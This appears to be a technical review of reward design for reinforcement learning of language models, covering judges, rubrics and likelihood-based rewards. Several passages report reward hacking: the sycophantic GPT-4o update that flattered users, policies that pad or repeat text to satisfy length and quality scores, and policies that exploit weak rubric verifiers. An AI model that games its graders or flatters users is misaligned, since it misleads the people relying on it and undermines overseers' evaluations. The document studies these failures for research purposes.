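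In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but it did not improve the gold score at a given distance. DeepSeek's decision to use preference rewards only in the last 400 steps fits that finding, since the small number of steps also limits how far the policy can move.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that averaging several reward models in an ensemble reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because all the models can make the same mistake, which the policy then learns to exploit.

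The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans and beliefs, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

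Before release, some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in a small trial. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, and it trusted these good results over the testers' concerns. Thumbs ratings from millions of users had removed the noise but not the bias. The trial couldn't expose that bias because it also relied on what users liked in the moment.

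Developers now try to prevent such failures, but strong models still seem to write for a grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is a commentator's impression of the model in use, not a measurement, and it does not identify the reward OpenAI used.

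### Judges that reason first

One fix is to have the judge write an analysis before its verdict. The strongest model in Ying and colleagues' table does this, and they conclude that judging taste may require intermediate reasoning. However, the 81.8% accuracy in their abstract is for one model in one language. Across the three reasoning reward models and both languages, accuracy averages about 64.6%, and the weakest model is at chance in Chinese. Among the prompted judges, the ability to reason was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (r = 0.08).

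*LitBench* reports the opposite result. A generative reward model trained to answer only "A" or "B" did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model. When Fein and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%. They had taken the reasoning from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, so the student may have learned a weaker judge's arguments. RM-R1's training added reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning ending in the right choice. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but no study has compared the two kinds of training on the same pairs of stories.

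The prompted judges in *LitBench* were correct 14.8% more often when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. In the 50 pairs that the researchers read themselves, the winning story often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, which a judge may be more likely to detect if it has followed the story to its end.

### Comparing instead of scoring

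The other common fix is to have the judge pick the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Absolute scores require the judge to apply the scale consistently, and competent stories tend to get the same few scores. If every story in a GRPO group gets an 8, the group provides no learning signal, but comparisons can still separate the stories.

Comparing outputs gives a modest measured gain in accuracy over rating them one at a time. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 60% when it compared proposals and 58% when it rated them individually. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that judges of scientific hypotheses improved when asked directly which hypothesis was better, partly because the question didn't allow a tie.

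Comparing two outputs also introduces its own bias, because the verdict can depend on the order in which they appear. In the study of hypotheses, verdicts shifted considerably when the two candidates were swapped, and also when "Is A better than B?" became "Is B worse than A?". In *TASTE*, changing the order moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks every question in both orders and counts it as correct only if both answers are right. A judge that always picks the first option then scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 25%, whereas simple averaging would give each of them 50%. In training, the equivalent is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. This requires judging every pair twice and removes only the order bias.

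A policy that writes 16 stories per prompt produces 120 possible pairs, too many to compare at every step. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reduces this to 15 by picking one of the stories as a temporary reference and comparing the others with it. Its judge is a generative reward model that works out principles for the task and critiques both texts before judging them. Each story gets a positive reward if it beats the reference and a negative one if it loses. The method needs no outside reference, and the standard rises as the policy improves. In the paper's comparison, training against a scalar reward model led to padding and to long explanations of the story's own merits, and the pairwise method led to less of both.

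*Writing-RL* (2025) compares the policy's text with a reference from outside the group. When the policy beats its reference for a prompt, training replaces that reference with a stronger one, so the reference stays slightly above the policy's level. This requires references of graded quality. The method also selects prompts by how much the policy can still improve on them, which avoids comparisons whose result is known in advance.

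*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) shows that a scalar quality score can work well when combined with other rewards. It continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B on about 30 billion tokens of long books, reports and papers, then applied GRPO without supervised fine-tuning. A Bradley-Terry model trained on writing preferences scored quality, a second reward checked length, and a third checked structure and repetition. The method computed an advantage for each reward separately and averaged the three, so that the reward with the widest scale couldn't dominate. The version that thought before writing scored lower at first than the version that wrote directly, but finished well ahead. This agrees with Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that thinking helps once a model has practised it on open-ended tasks.

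The policy still showed signs of reward hacking. It sometimes met the length target by repeating itself in slightly different words, which the repetition check missed, and it overused expressions that the quality model scored highly. Extra rewards prevent only the exploits that developers anticipate, and neither fault is surprising given Gao and colleagues' curves.

### What laboratories report using

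Technical reports show developers moving from a single scalar score to judges that are given reference answers or written criteria. Alibaba's May 2025 report on the Qwen3 models describes three kinds of reward in the last stage of training: rules where a program could check the output, a language model's score where a reference answer existed, and a reward model trained on human preferences for everything else. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, published two months later, describes the model comparing pairs of its own outputs using written criteria. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes a generative reward model with separate criteria for each prompt.

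*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) trained Ling-3.0-Flash to write small web applications, using a reward with gates. Output in the wrong format or with errors in its source code gets 0, and an application that would fail when run gets 0.1. Only working applications go on to a judge, which gives them more than 0.2 and up to 1. The judge also identifies the code responsible for each fault. If the output did worse than its group, training pushes up to three times as hard against those tokens as against the rest. On one benchmark, the trained model passed 14.4 percentage points more of the tests than it had after supervised fine-tuning. You can't test a story by running it, but a similar gate could reject stories that ignore the prompt before they reach the judge.

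### Why the stories become alike

Even an accurate reward has a side effect. The objective with the KL penalty has a known solution, the policy that would score best if training were perfect:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives Hiro a clever trick in 40% of its stories and uses other plots in the rest, and that the trick scores 0.2 higher than the other plots. By the Bradley-Terry formula, readers would prefer the trick in only 55% of comparisons. But the best policy uses it in 83% of its stories with β = 0.1 and in 97% with β = 0.05, even though the reward model has made no error.

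*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models trained with a reward from human preferences handled unfamiliar prompts better than models trained only on examples, but their outputs were substantially less varied. This loss of variety matters more for fiction than for answering questions, since a reader who asks for five stories wants five different ones. Good writing may also be more varied than mediocre writing. In the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, the lengths of the preferred texts had a standard deviation about three times that of the rejected ones (1,801.9 against 593.4), which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that mediocre writing converges on a formula.

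A higher β slows the narrowing but also limits the improvement. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) instead gives examples more weight in preference learning the more they differ from others written for the same prompt. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was nearly as diverse as a human-written collection, with quality similar to that of the best models in the comparison. The same measure of difference could be added to a GRPO reward, because each group already contains several stories for one prompt. The reward would also need a quality score, because otherwise the easiest way for the model to increase it could be to write bad stories that differ from the good ones in the group.

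## Writing the criteria down as a rubric

A reader who prefers one Hiro story to another can usually give reasons, for example that the ending surprised her or that the god's objection came to nothing. A reward model compresses all such reasons into one number, and a developer can't see which of them it reflects. A rubric states the reasons in advance. Someone writes criteria for the prompt and gives each a weight, a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a program adds up the marks:

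r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if output y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is that criterion's weight. The result lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO uses it like any other reward. If the only criterion is "the answer matches", the formula gives the verifiable reward used in mathematics.

The best-known version, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025), builds rubrics for medical and scientific questions. One prompt describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150, because rapid overcorrection is risky. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria. The table shortens five of them and uses the weights from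 the training runs. The two answers are invented. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
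| Says that the test results indicate severe acidosis | optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 3.9 | 1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33 | 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 |

A pitfall criterion describes a likely mistake, and an answer gets the criterion's weight if it avoids that mistake. Answer B correctly scores higher than A, but A still gets a third of the marks even though its advice could harm the patient. An answer that met all five criteria and added three false statements would get the full 1.0, because none of the criteria checks for false statements.

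### What a rubric adds to a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the baseline, it gave each output one overall score from 1 to 10. The best rubric variant improved on the baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that variant, the judge read all the criteria and then chose an overall score, which worked better than the fixed weights in the table. Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse because it missed what each question required.

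A smaller experiment helps separate the rubric from the information in it. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and the output | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 23.9% |
| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| a rubric by a model that had not seen the reference | 32.0% |
| a rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| a rubric by a model that had seen the reference | 35.9% |

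A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points and a rubric alone by 8.1. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge any specific description of a good answer. Using both added about four more points. Fine-tuning directly on the expert answers gave a score of only 20.4%. The weights seem to matter little, since rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% in a separate ablation, against 37.2% with them.

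### Who writes the criteria

Experts are expensive, so language models write most training rubrics, but a bad rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another experiment, on 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics emphasised surface features such as format and length, and left out unstated requirements such as whether a plan was feasible.

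These results seem to conflict with the last two rows of the table, where a model's rubrics did as well as the physicians'. Access to a reference answer probably explains the difference. The policy trained on rubrics by OpenAI's o3-mini scored 35.9% when o3-mini was given reference answers and 32.4% when it wasn't. The strength of the model writing the rubrics made less difference. Without reference answers, the policy scored 31.9% with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o.

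A reference also brings back the limit of distillation. In the bicarbonate example, the 150 mEq dose comes from the reference, so a well-argued answer with a different dose fails an essential criterion. If the reference is wrong, the policy earns reward for repeating the error. When a strong model writes both the reference and the rubric, the policy can learn only what that model includes in the criteria. The limit is looser than in distillation, though, because the policy doesn't have to copy the teacher's sentences. It can explore and may meet the criteria with an output better than any the teacher would have written.

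### Checks taken from a good output

If the criteria come from a reference anyway, a program can do some of the marking. Researchers at Huawei and the City University of Hong Kong, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini list the key points of each reference and then pick out short keywords for each point, about 15% of the text in all. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's output. For each key point it computes

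length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword sequence

and averages the results over the key points. The longest common subsequence is the longest run of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the reference has "deficit, partial, risk" and the output has "partial, deficit, risk", the subsequence has two words and the score is 2/3. With three references per prompt, each key point takes its best match. A second reward covers style, using small Python functions that GPT-4o-mini wrote to test properties such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the two.

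No judge runs during training, so the reward adds only 0.71% to the computation needed with random rewards. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B, the method averaged 31.1 on five instruction-following benchmarks, against 28.8 for a reward model and 28.3 for a judge with a rubric. Jiang and colleagues stress that it beat supervised fine-tuning that used ten times as much data, but the margin was small, at 31.1 to 30.5 for the 3B model and 39.8 to 38.5 for the 7B.

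The formula rewards matching keywords rather than meaning, so a synonym earns nothing, and a bare list of the right keywords in the right order would earn the full content reward. Keywords are a reasonable proxy for quality in explanations and advice, where good answers share much of their vocabulary. They would be a poor proxy in fiction. If Hiro skips the tutorial in the reference story and suffers for it later, an equally good story in which he befriends the god would contain few of the reference's keywords.

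### Criteria written for each comparison

Criteria written before the policy produces anything may not cover what distinguishes its outputs. At Alibaba, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, had the judge write new criteria for every pair. It first lists the differences between the two outputs, then turns them into weighted criteria, following a fixed guide on how to write a rubric. On each criterion it gives a verdict v from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average:

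s = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Suppose Hiro's shortcuts have consequences in one story and not in the other. The judge might give "the speedrun has a cost" a weight of 3 and a verdict of +2, "the jokes land" a weight of 2 and a verdict of −1, and "the prompt's dialogue appears" a weight of 1 and a verdict of 0. The first story then scores (6 − 2 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. In training, each output is compared with one randomly chosen member of its group, as in *Writing-Zero*, and automatic checks add or subtract a fixed amount.

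Listing the differences explicitly improved the result. On RewardBench v2, a test of agreement with known preferences, the full system scored 90.7, compared with 88.9 without the list. With criteria written from the prompt alone, it scored 86.2. Scoring each output separately gave 86.1.

The evidence from training is less persuasive. Replacing a scalar reward model with this system raised a policy's average over five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. Over 70% of that gain came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing, so the policy's own writing may not have improved. Its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

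### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers, either by getting the judge to credit criteria it hasn't met or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a later Scale AI group that included some of the same researchers, measured the two effects separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. The training judges, which they call verifiers, were GPT-4o-mini (weak) and GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same outputs but was not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one on 92% of both.

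To detect verifier errors, the researchers computed the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training verifier since the previous checkpoint that all three panel judges judged unmet. Under the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

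The researchers classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three types of error, roughly equal in frequency. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier gave credit when the answer met only some of them. For example, a verifier might credit an answer for recommending a partial correction when the criterion also asked for the reason. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something the answer only implied as stated. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a compound criterion into single claims should therefore help with any verifier, although the researchers didn't test this.

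They did find a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak verifiers' scores kept rising almost to the end.

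### When the verifier is right and the answers get worse

The more troubling result concerns the strong verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy with the model it had started from. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. The same three judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse:

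| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of something, such as a false claim. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, because nobody has yet trained the same policy on a rebalanced rubric.

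A stronger verifier also reduces this damage. With one, overall quality fell by about one point instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric. A verifier that applied the criteria perfectly would still miss whatever they leave out.

The finding also affects how to interpret scores on HealthBench, which grades answers with a rubric. The medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the HealthBench prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner. The same effect could explain part of the 31% gain that Gunjal and colleagues report on HealthBench. It can't explain their gain on GPQA-Diamond, because padding doesn't help on a multiple-choice test.

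### Repairs

One way to rely less on the judge is to have a program check the criteria that it can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training models to answer questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The copying model never sees the target or the image, so it can't fill in a value that the answer lacks. A judge marks the remaining criteria. Failing any essential criterion sets the whole reward to zero.

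With three sets of training data, the method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for rewarding the final answer alone. In an audit using deliberately bad answers, the system wrongly credited 18.0% of criteria, compared with 21.2% without the programs and 22.4% when the models could see the targets and images. The improvement is modest and depends on having values to check. The zero rule also needs careful labels. In the bicarbonate example, it would rightly give A zero, but it would also give B zero because the formula is labelled essential in the rubric.

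The rubric can also change during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes DR Tulu, a system trained to write research reports, whose developers added negative criteria as new exploits appeared. This addresses the shortage of absence criteria, but only after the policy has found each exploit.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, add a new criterion every 100 steps. They chose this interval because, when they trained models on single criteria for 200 steps, the score on the criterion kept rising but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the other four have 0.125 each. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair among eight stories, and a story's reward is the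 share of the other seven that it beats.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model at the start of training, so the method needs no stronger teacher. It relies on the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues define the gap as the average quality of the output a model picks from N of its own, minus the average quality of a single output. A positive gap shows only that the model picks better than chance. They found a positive gap for Qwen3-4B and a larger one for Qwen3-8B, and both grew with N. However, GPT-5.2 rated the quality, so the result could partly reflect preferences the models share.

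The human evaluation is better evidence. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, against 57.5% for a model trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric. The fixed-rubric model stopped improving within a few hundred steps, while the new method was still improving after 1,000. On HealthBench, the gain over the original was 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. After training on its own judgments, the 4B model still lost to the larger, untrained Qwen3-8B in 60% of comparisons. The method also takes a lot of computation, since eight stories make 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

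### Tasks that resist being split into criteria

Motwani and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method, adding criteria gradually and judging answers in pairs, separately. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually with absolute scores gave a gain of 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6%. For fiction, the same version won only 55.7% of comparisons, while pairwise judging with a fixed rubric won 69.6%. They attribute the difference to the criteria. Comparison helps more when a criterion is a matter of degree, such as whether a story has a clear plot, than when it is fairly definite, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects.

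Rubrics therefore suit tasks where a good output consists largely of parts that a reader can check one by one, such as medical advice, instructions with many constraints, and the coverage and citations of a research report. They suit fiction, humour and the argument of an essay much less, because the value of one part depends on the others. For example, a twist is good only if the earlier scenes prepared for it, but if "has a twist" and "has foreshadowing" are separate criteria, a story will get credit for both even when the two are unrelated. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls this entanglement, and notes that adding criteria creates more ways for them to interfere with each other.

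Adding criteria can't remove the problem entirely. The survey cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some possible standard of quality has zero correlation with the rubric's score. This is a worst case, and real readers' standards may be much closer to the rubric. But five yes-or-no criteria allow only 32 patterns of marks, and two Hiro stories with the same pattern get the same reward even if one is dull and the other delightful. For tasks like this, a rubric is more useful for rejecting stories that fail the prompt than for choosing the best of those that pass.

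## Using the probability of a good output as the reward

A rubric written from a good story keeps a few of its features and drops the rest. The whole story can serve as the reward instead. The policy reads the prompt and writes a reasoning trace, and a program then appends the reference output where the policy's own output would have gone. One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the reference, and a trace earns more if it makes the reference more probable. The method needs no judge, and its data are the same pairs of prompt and good output that supervised fine-tuning uses. (Wang and colleagues use the same quantity to search for traces, without training on it as a reward.)

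*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) states the assumption behind this reward, that making a good chapter more probable will also improve the chapters a model writes. The assumption could fail because the reward doesn't depend on the story the policy writes. A trace that leads to a different but equally good story gets little reward, as it does when the reward uses keywords taken from a reference.

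### From token probabilities to a reward

Here y* is the reference and π is the policy. In the earlier example, the four words "Hiro skipped the tutorial" had probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 without a trace, and 1/2 each after a good trace.

The simplest reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole reference. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method VeriFree and justifies it for problems that have one right answer. If the policy would give that answer in 80% of its attempts after a given trace, the expected verifiable reward for the trace is 0.8. VeriFree uses 0.8 as the reward instead of sampling an answer and scoring it 1 or 0, which keeps the average gradient the same and reduces the noise. On MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of exam questions, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3%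 to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a separate verifier model.

A product of token probabilities can depend heavily on one token. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the mean token probability. It subtracts the mean probability that the policy gives the reference answer without a reasoning trace, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for the paper's own run of VeriFree and 52.0 for a system with a trained verifier. All seven benchmarks have checkable answers, and VeriFree had used only reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

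The table applies these and some related rewards to the four words.

| Reward | Formula | Value for the good trace |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | π(y* \| x, z) | 1/16 = 0.06 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | mean of the token probabilities, minus the mean without a trace | 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16 |
| Log-probability | log π(y* \| x, z) | −2.77 |
| Average log-probability | log π(y* \| x, z) / number of tokens | −0.69 |
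| Perplexity improvement (VR-CLI) | 1 − PPL(y* \| x, z) / PPL(y* \| x) | 1 − 2 / 3.36 = 41% |

VR-CLI is Gurung and Lapata's reward. *NOVER* (2025) ranks the reasoning traces in a group by the perplexity of the reference given each trace, and uses the rank as the reward.

### Better traces or a better-learned reference

A reward from a judge is a fixed number as far as the policy's weights are concerned. Here the policy's own probabilities determine the reward, so training can raise it in two ways: by changing the traces, or by making the reference more probable after the traces the policy already writes. The gradient, meaning the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, has a term for each. For any reward R(z) that depends on the policy,

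∇ Σ_z π(z | x) R(z) = Σ_z π(z | x) · [R(z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇R(z)]

because ∇π = π · ∇log π. Putting in the two main rewards gives

VeriFree: E[π(y* | x, z) · ∇log π(z | x) + π(y* | x, z) · ∇log π(y* | x, z)]

log-probability: E[log π(y* | x, z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y* | x, z)]

where E is the average over traces the policy writes. In both lines, the first term is reinforcement learning on the trace. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference, with the trace in the context.

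These methods differ in how much weight they give the fine-tuning term. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a reasoning trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the right answer is 6. With a log-probability reward, the fine-tuning term still trains the model at full weight to answer 6 after that trace, which might teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives the example a small weight because 6 is improbable after that trace. RLPR and NOVER have no fine-tuning term. They treat the reward as a fixed number and use it to reinforce both the trace and the output the policy wrote after it.

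### What the log-probability reward optimises

A model that reasons before writing can reach the same story through many traces. Its true probability of writing y* is the sum over all of them:

π(y* | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y* | x, z) = E[π(y* | x, z)]

Ordinary language-model training maximises the logarithm of this quantity. Nobody can enumerate every trace, and a few samples give a biased estimate of the logarithm's gradient. Jensen's inequality gives a usable substitute. The logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs:

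log E[π(y* | x, z)] ≥ E[log π(y* | x, z)]

The right-hand side is the expected log-probability reward, so raising this reward raises a lower bound on the true log-likelihood. Suppose the policy writes two traces equally often, and the four words have probability 1/16 after one and 1/128 after the other. The log of the average probability (0.035) is −3.35, and the average of the log-probabilities is −3.81. The gap of 0.46 is the KL divergence between the policy's distribution over the traces (1/2 and 1/2) and the distribution given the reference (8/9 and 1/9). The gap is zero only if every trace makes the reference equally probable.

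Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, tighten the bound by averaging over n traces before taking the logarithm:

L_n = E[log((π(y* | x, z₁) + … + π(y* | x, z_n)) / n)]

As n grows, L_n rises towards the true log-likelihood. The JEPO method uses n = 4. It credits each trace with the log of the group's average minus the same log computed without that trace, and it keeps the fine-tuning term.

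### Why raw probability fails on long outputs

An output much longer than the four words above has a probability too small to be a useful reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Meta in which a trained Llama model gave reference proofs an average log-probability of about −1.11 per token. At that rate, a 300-token output has a log-probability of −333 and a probability of about 10^−145. If a better trace raises the average to −1.10, the total becomes −330 and the output is 20 times as probable. Both raw probabilities are effectively zero as rewards, and the common 32-bit number format can't store a positive value below about 10^−45. The log-probability rewards differ by 3, which is plenty for training.

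The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also recommends log-probabilities over sequence probabilities for long references. Mean token probability also avoids the problem of sequence probabilities shrinking with length.

Tang and colleagues warn against dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, which made JEPO work badly on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the division made little difference when the reward was the plain log-probability. These findings are compatible, because dividing every log-probability in a group by the same number, such as 300, doesn't change which trace scores highest. But JEPO averages probabilities across traces, and dividing first shrinks a difference of 3 between two log-probabilities to 0.01, so good and bad traces count almost equally in the average.

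### Meta's comparison

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of these rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short, checkable answers. Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with responses, and NuminaProof, a set of theorems with proofs, have long reference outputs and about 50,000 examples each. They sampled 32 traces per prompt from the policy on the short-answer datasets and four on the long-output ones.

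On mathematics, the likelihood rewards did as well as rewards based on checking the answer. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the model always picks its most probable next token, then when it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

| Model and data | Checked answer | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
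| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

In the one case where log-probability trails on the first figure, the gap is much smaller than the spread between training runs. The large drop under sampling occurs because a log-probability reward severely penalizes giving the right answer no chance, while a probability reward hardly distinguishes that from giving it a 1% chance. The model trained with log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. This also lowers its perplexity on the reference answers, which is 2.2 for Llama on MATH, compared with 13.9 when training uses checked answers. Supervised fine-tuning without traces reached only 10 to 18% accuracy, so the traces substantially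 improved accuracy on these problems.

This did not hold for long outputs. The next table gives the average log-probability per token of held-out references, where higher is better, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets. About five tokens of each trace are formatting.

| Model and data | Before training | Probability | Log-probability | JEPO | SFT, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
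| Llama, NuminaProof | −1.287 (474) | −1.286 (470) | −1.112 (9) | −1.110 (34) | −1.113 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | −1.184 (226) | −1.186 (225) | −1.017 (5) | −1.022 (14) | −1.017 |
| Llama, Alpaca | −1.349 (134) | −1.577 (59) | −0.940 (14) | −0.944 (15) | −0.938 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | −1.397 (84) | −1.298 (17) | −0.890 (17) | −0.898 (17) | −0.891 |

Models trained with the probability reward learned almost nothing about proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning, but did so by shrinking the traces to about ten tokens. RLPR's mean token probability ended slightly behind, with traces of about the same length. For Llama on NuminaProof, averaging over 32 traces gave the same log-probability as using one, to four decimal places. The Jensen gap had closed because the choice of trace no longer affected the probability of the proof.

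### Why the traces disappear

To find out why traces get shorter, Kwiatkowski and colleagues examined the models before reinforcement learning. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and found that longer traces for the same problem tended to give the reference a lower log-probability. The reference was also more probable directly after the question than after a trace. GRPO and similar methods compare traces for the same prompt, so the first updates favour short ones. On mathematics, the traces shortened early in training and then grew back, but on tasks with long outputs they did not grow back.

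The researchers offer two explanations for this but consider neither complete. One is that credit is harder to assign in a long trace, so useful long traces take more training to emerge. If so, a penalty on short traces should have helped, but it didn't. The other is that a model writing a long output can reason internally as it goes, while an answer of a few tokens is too short for that.

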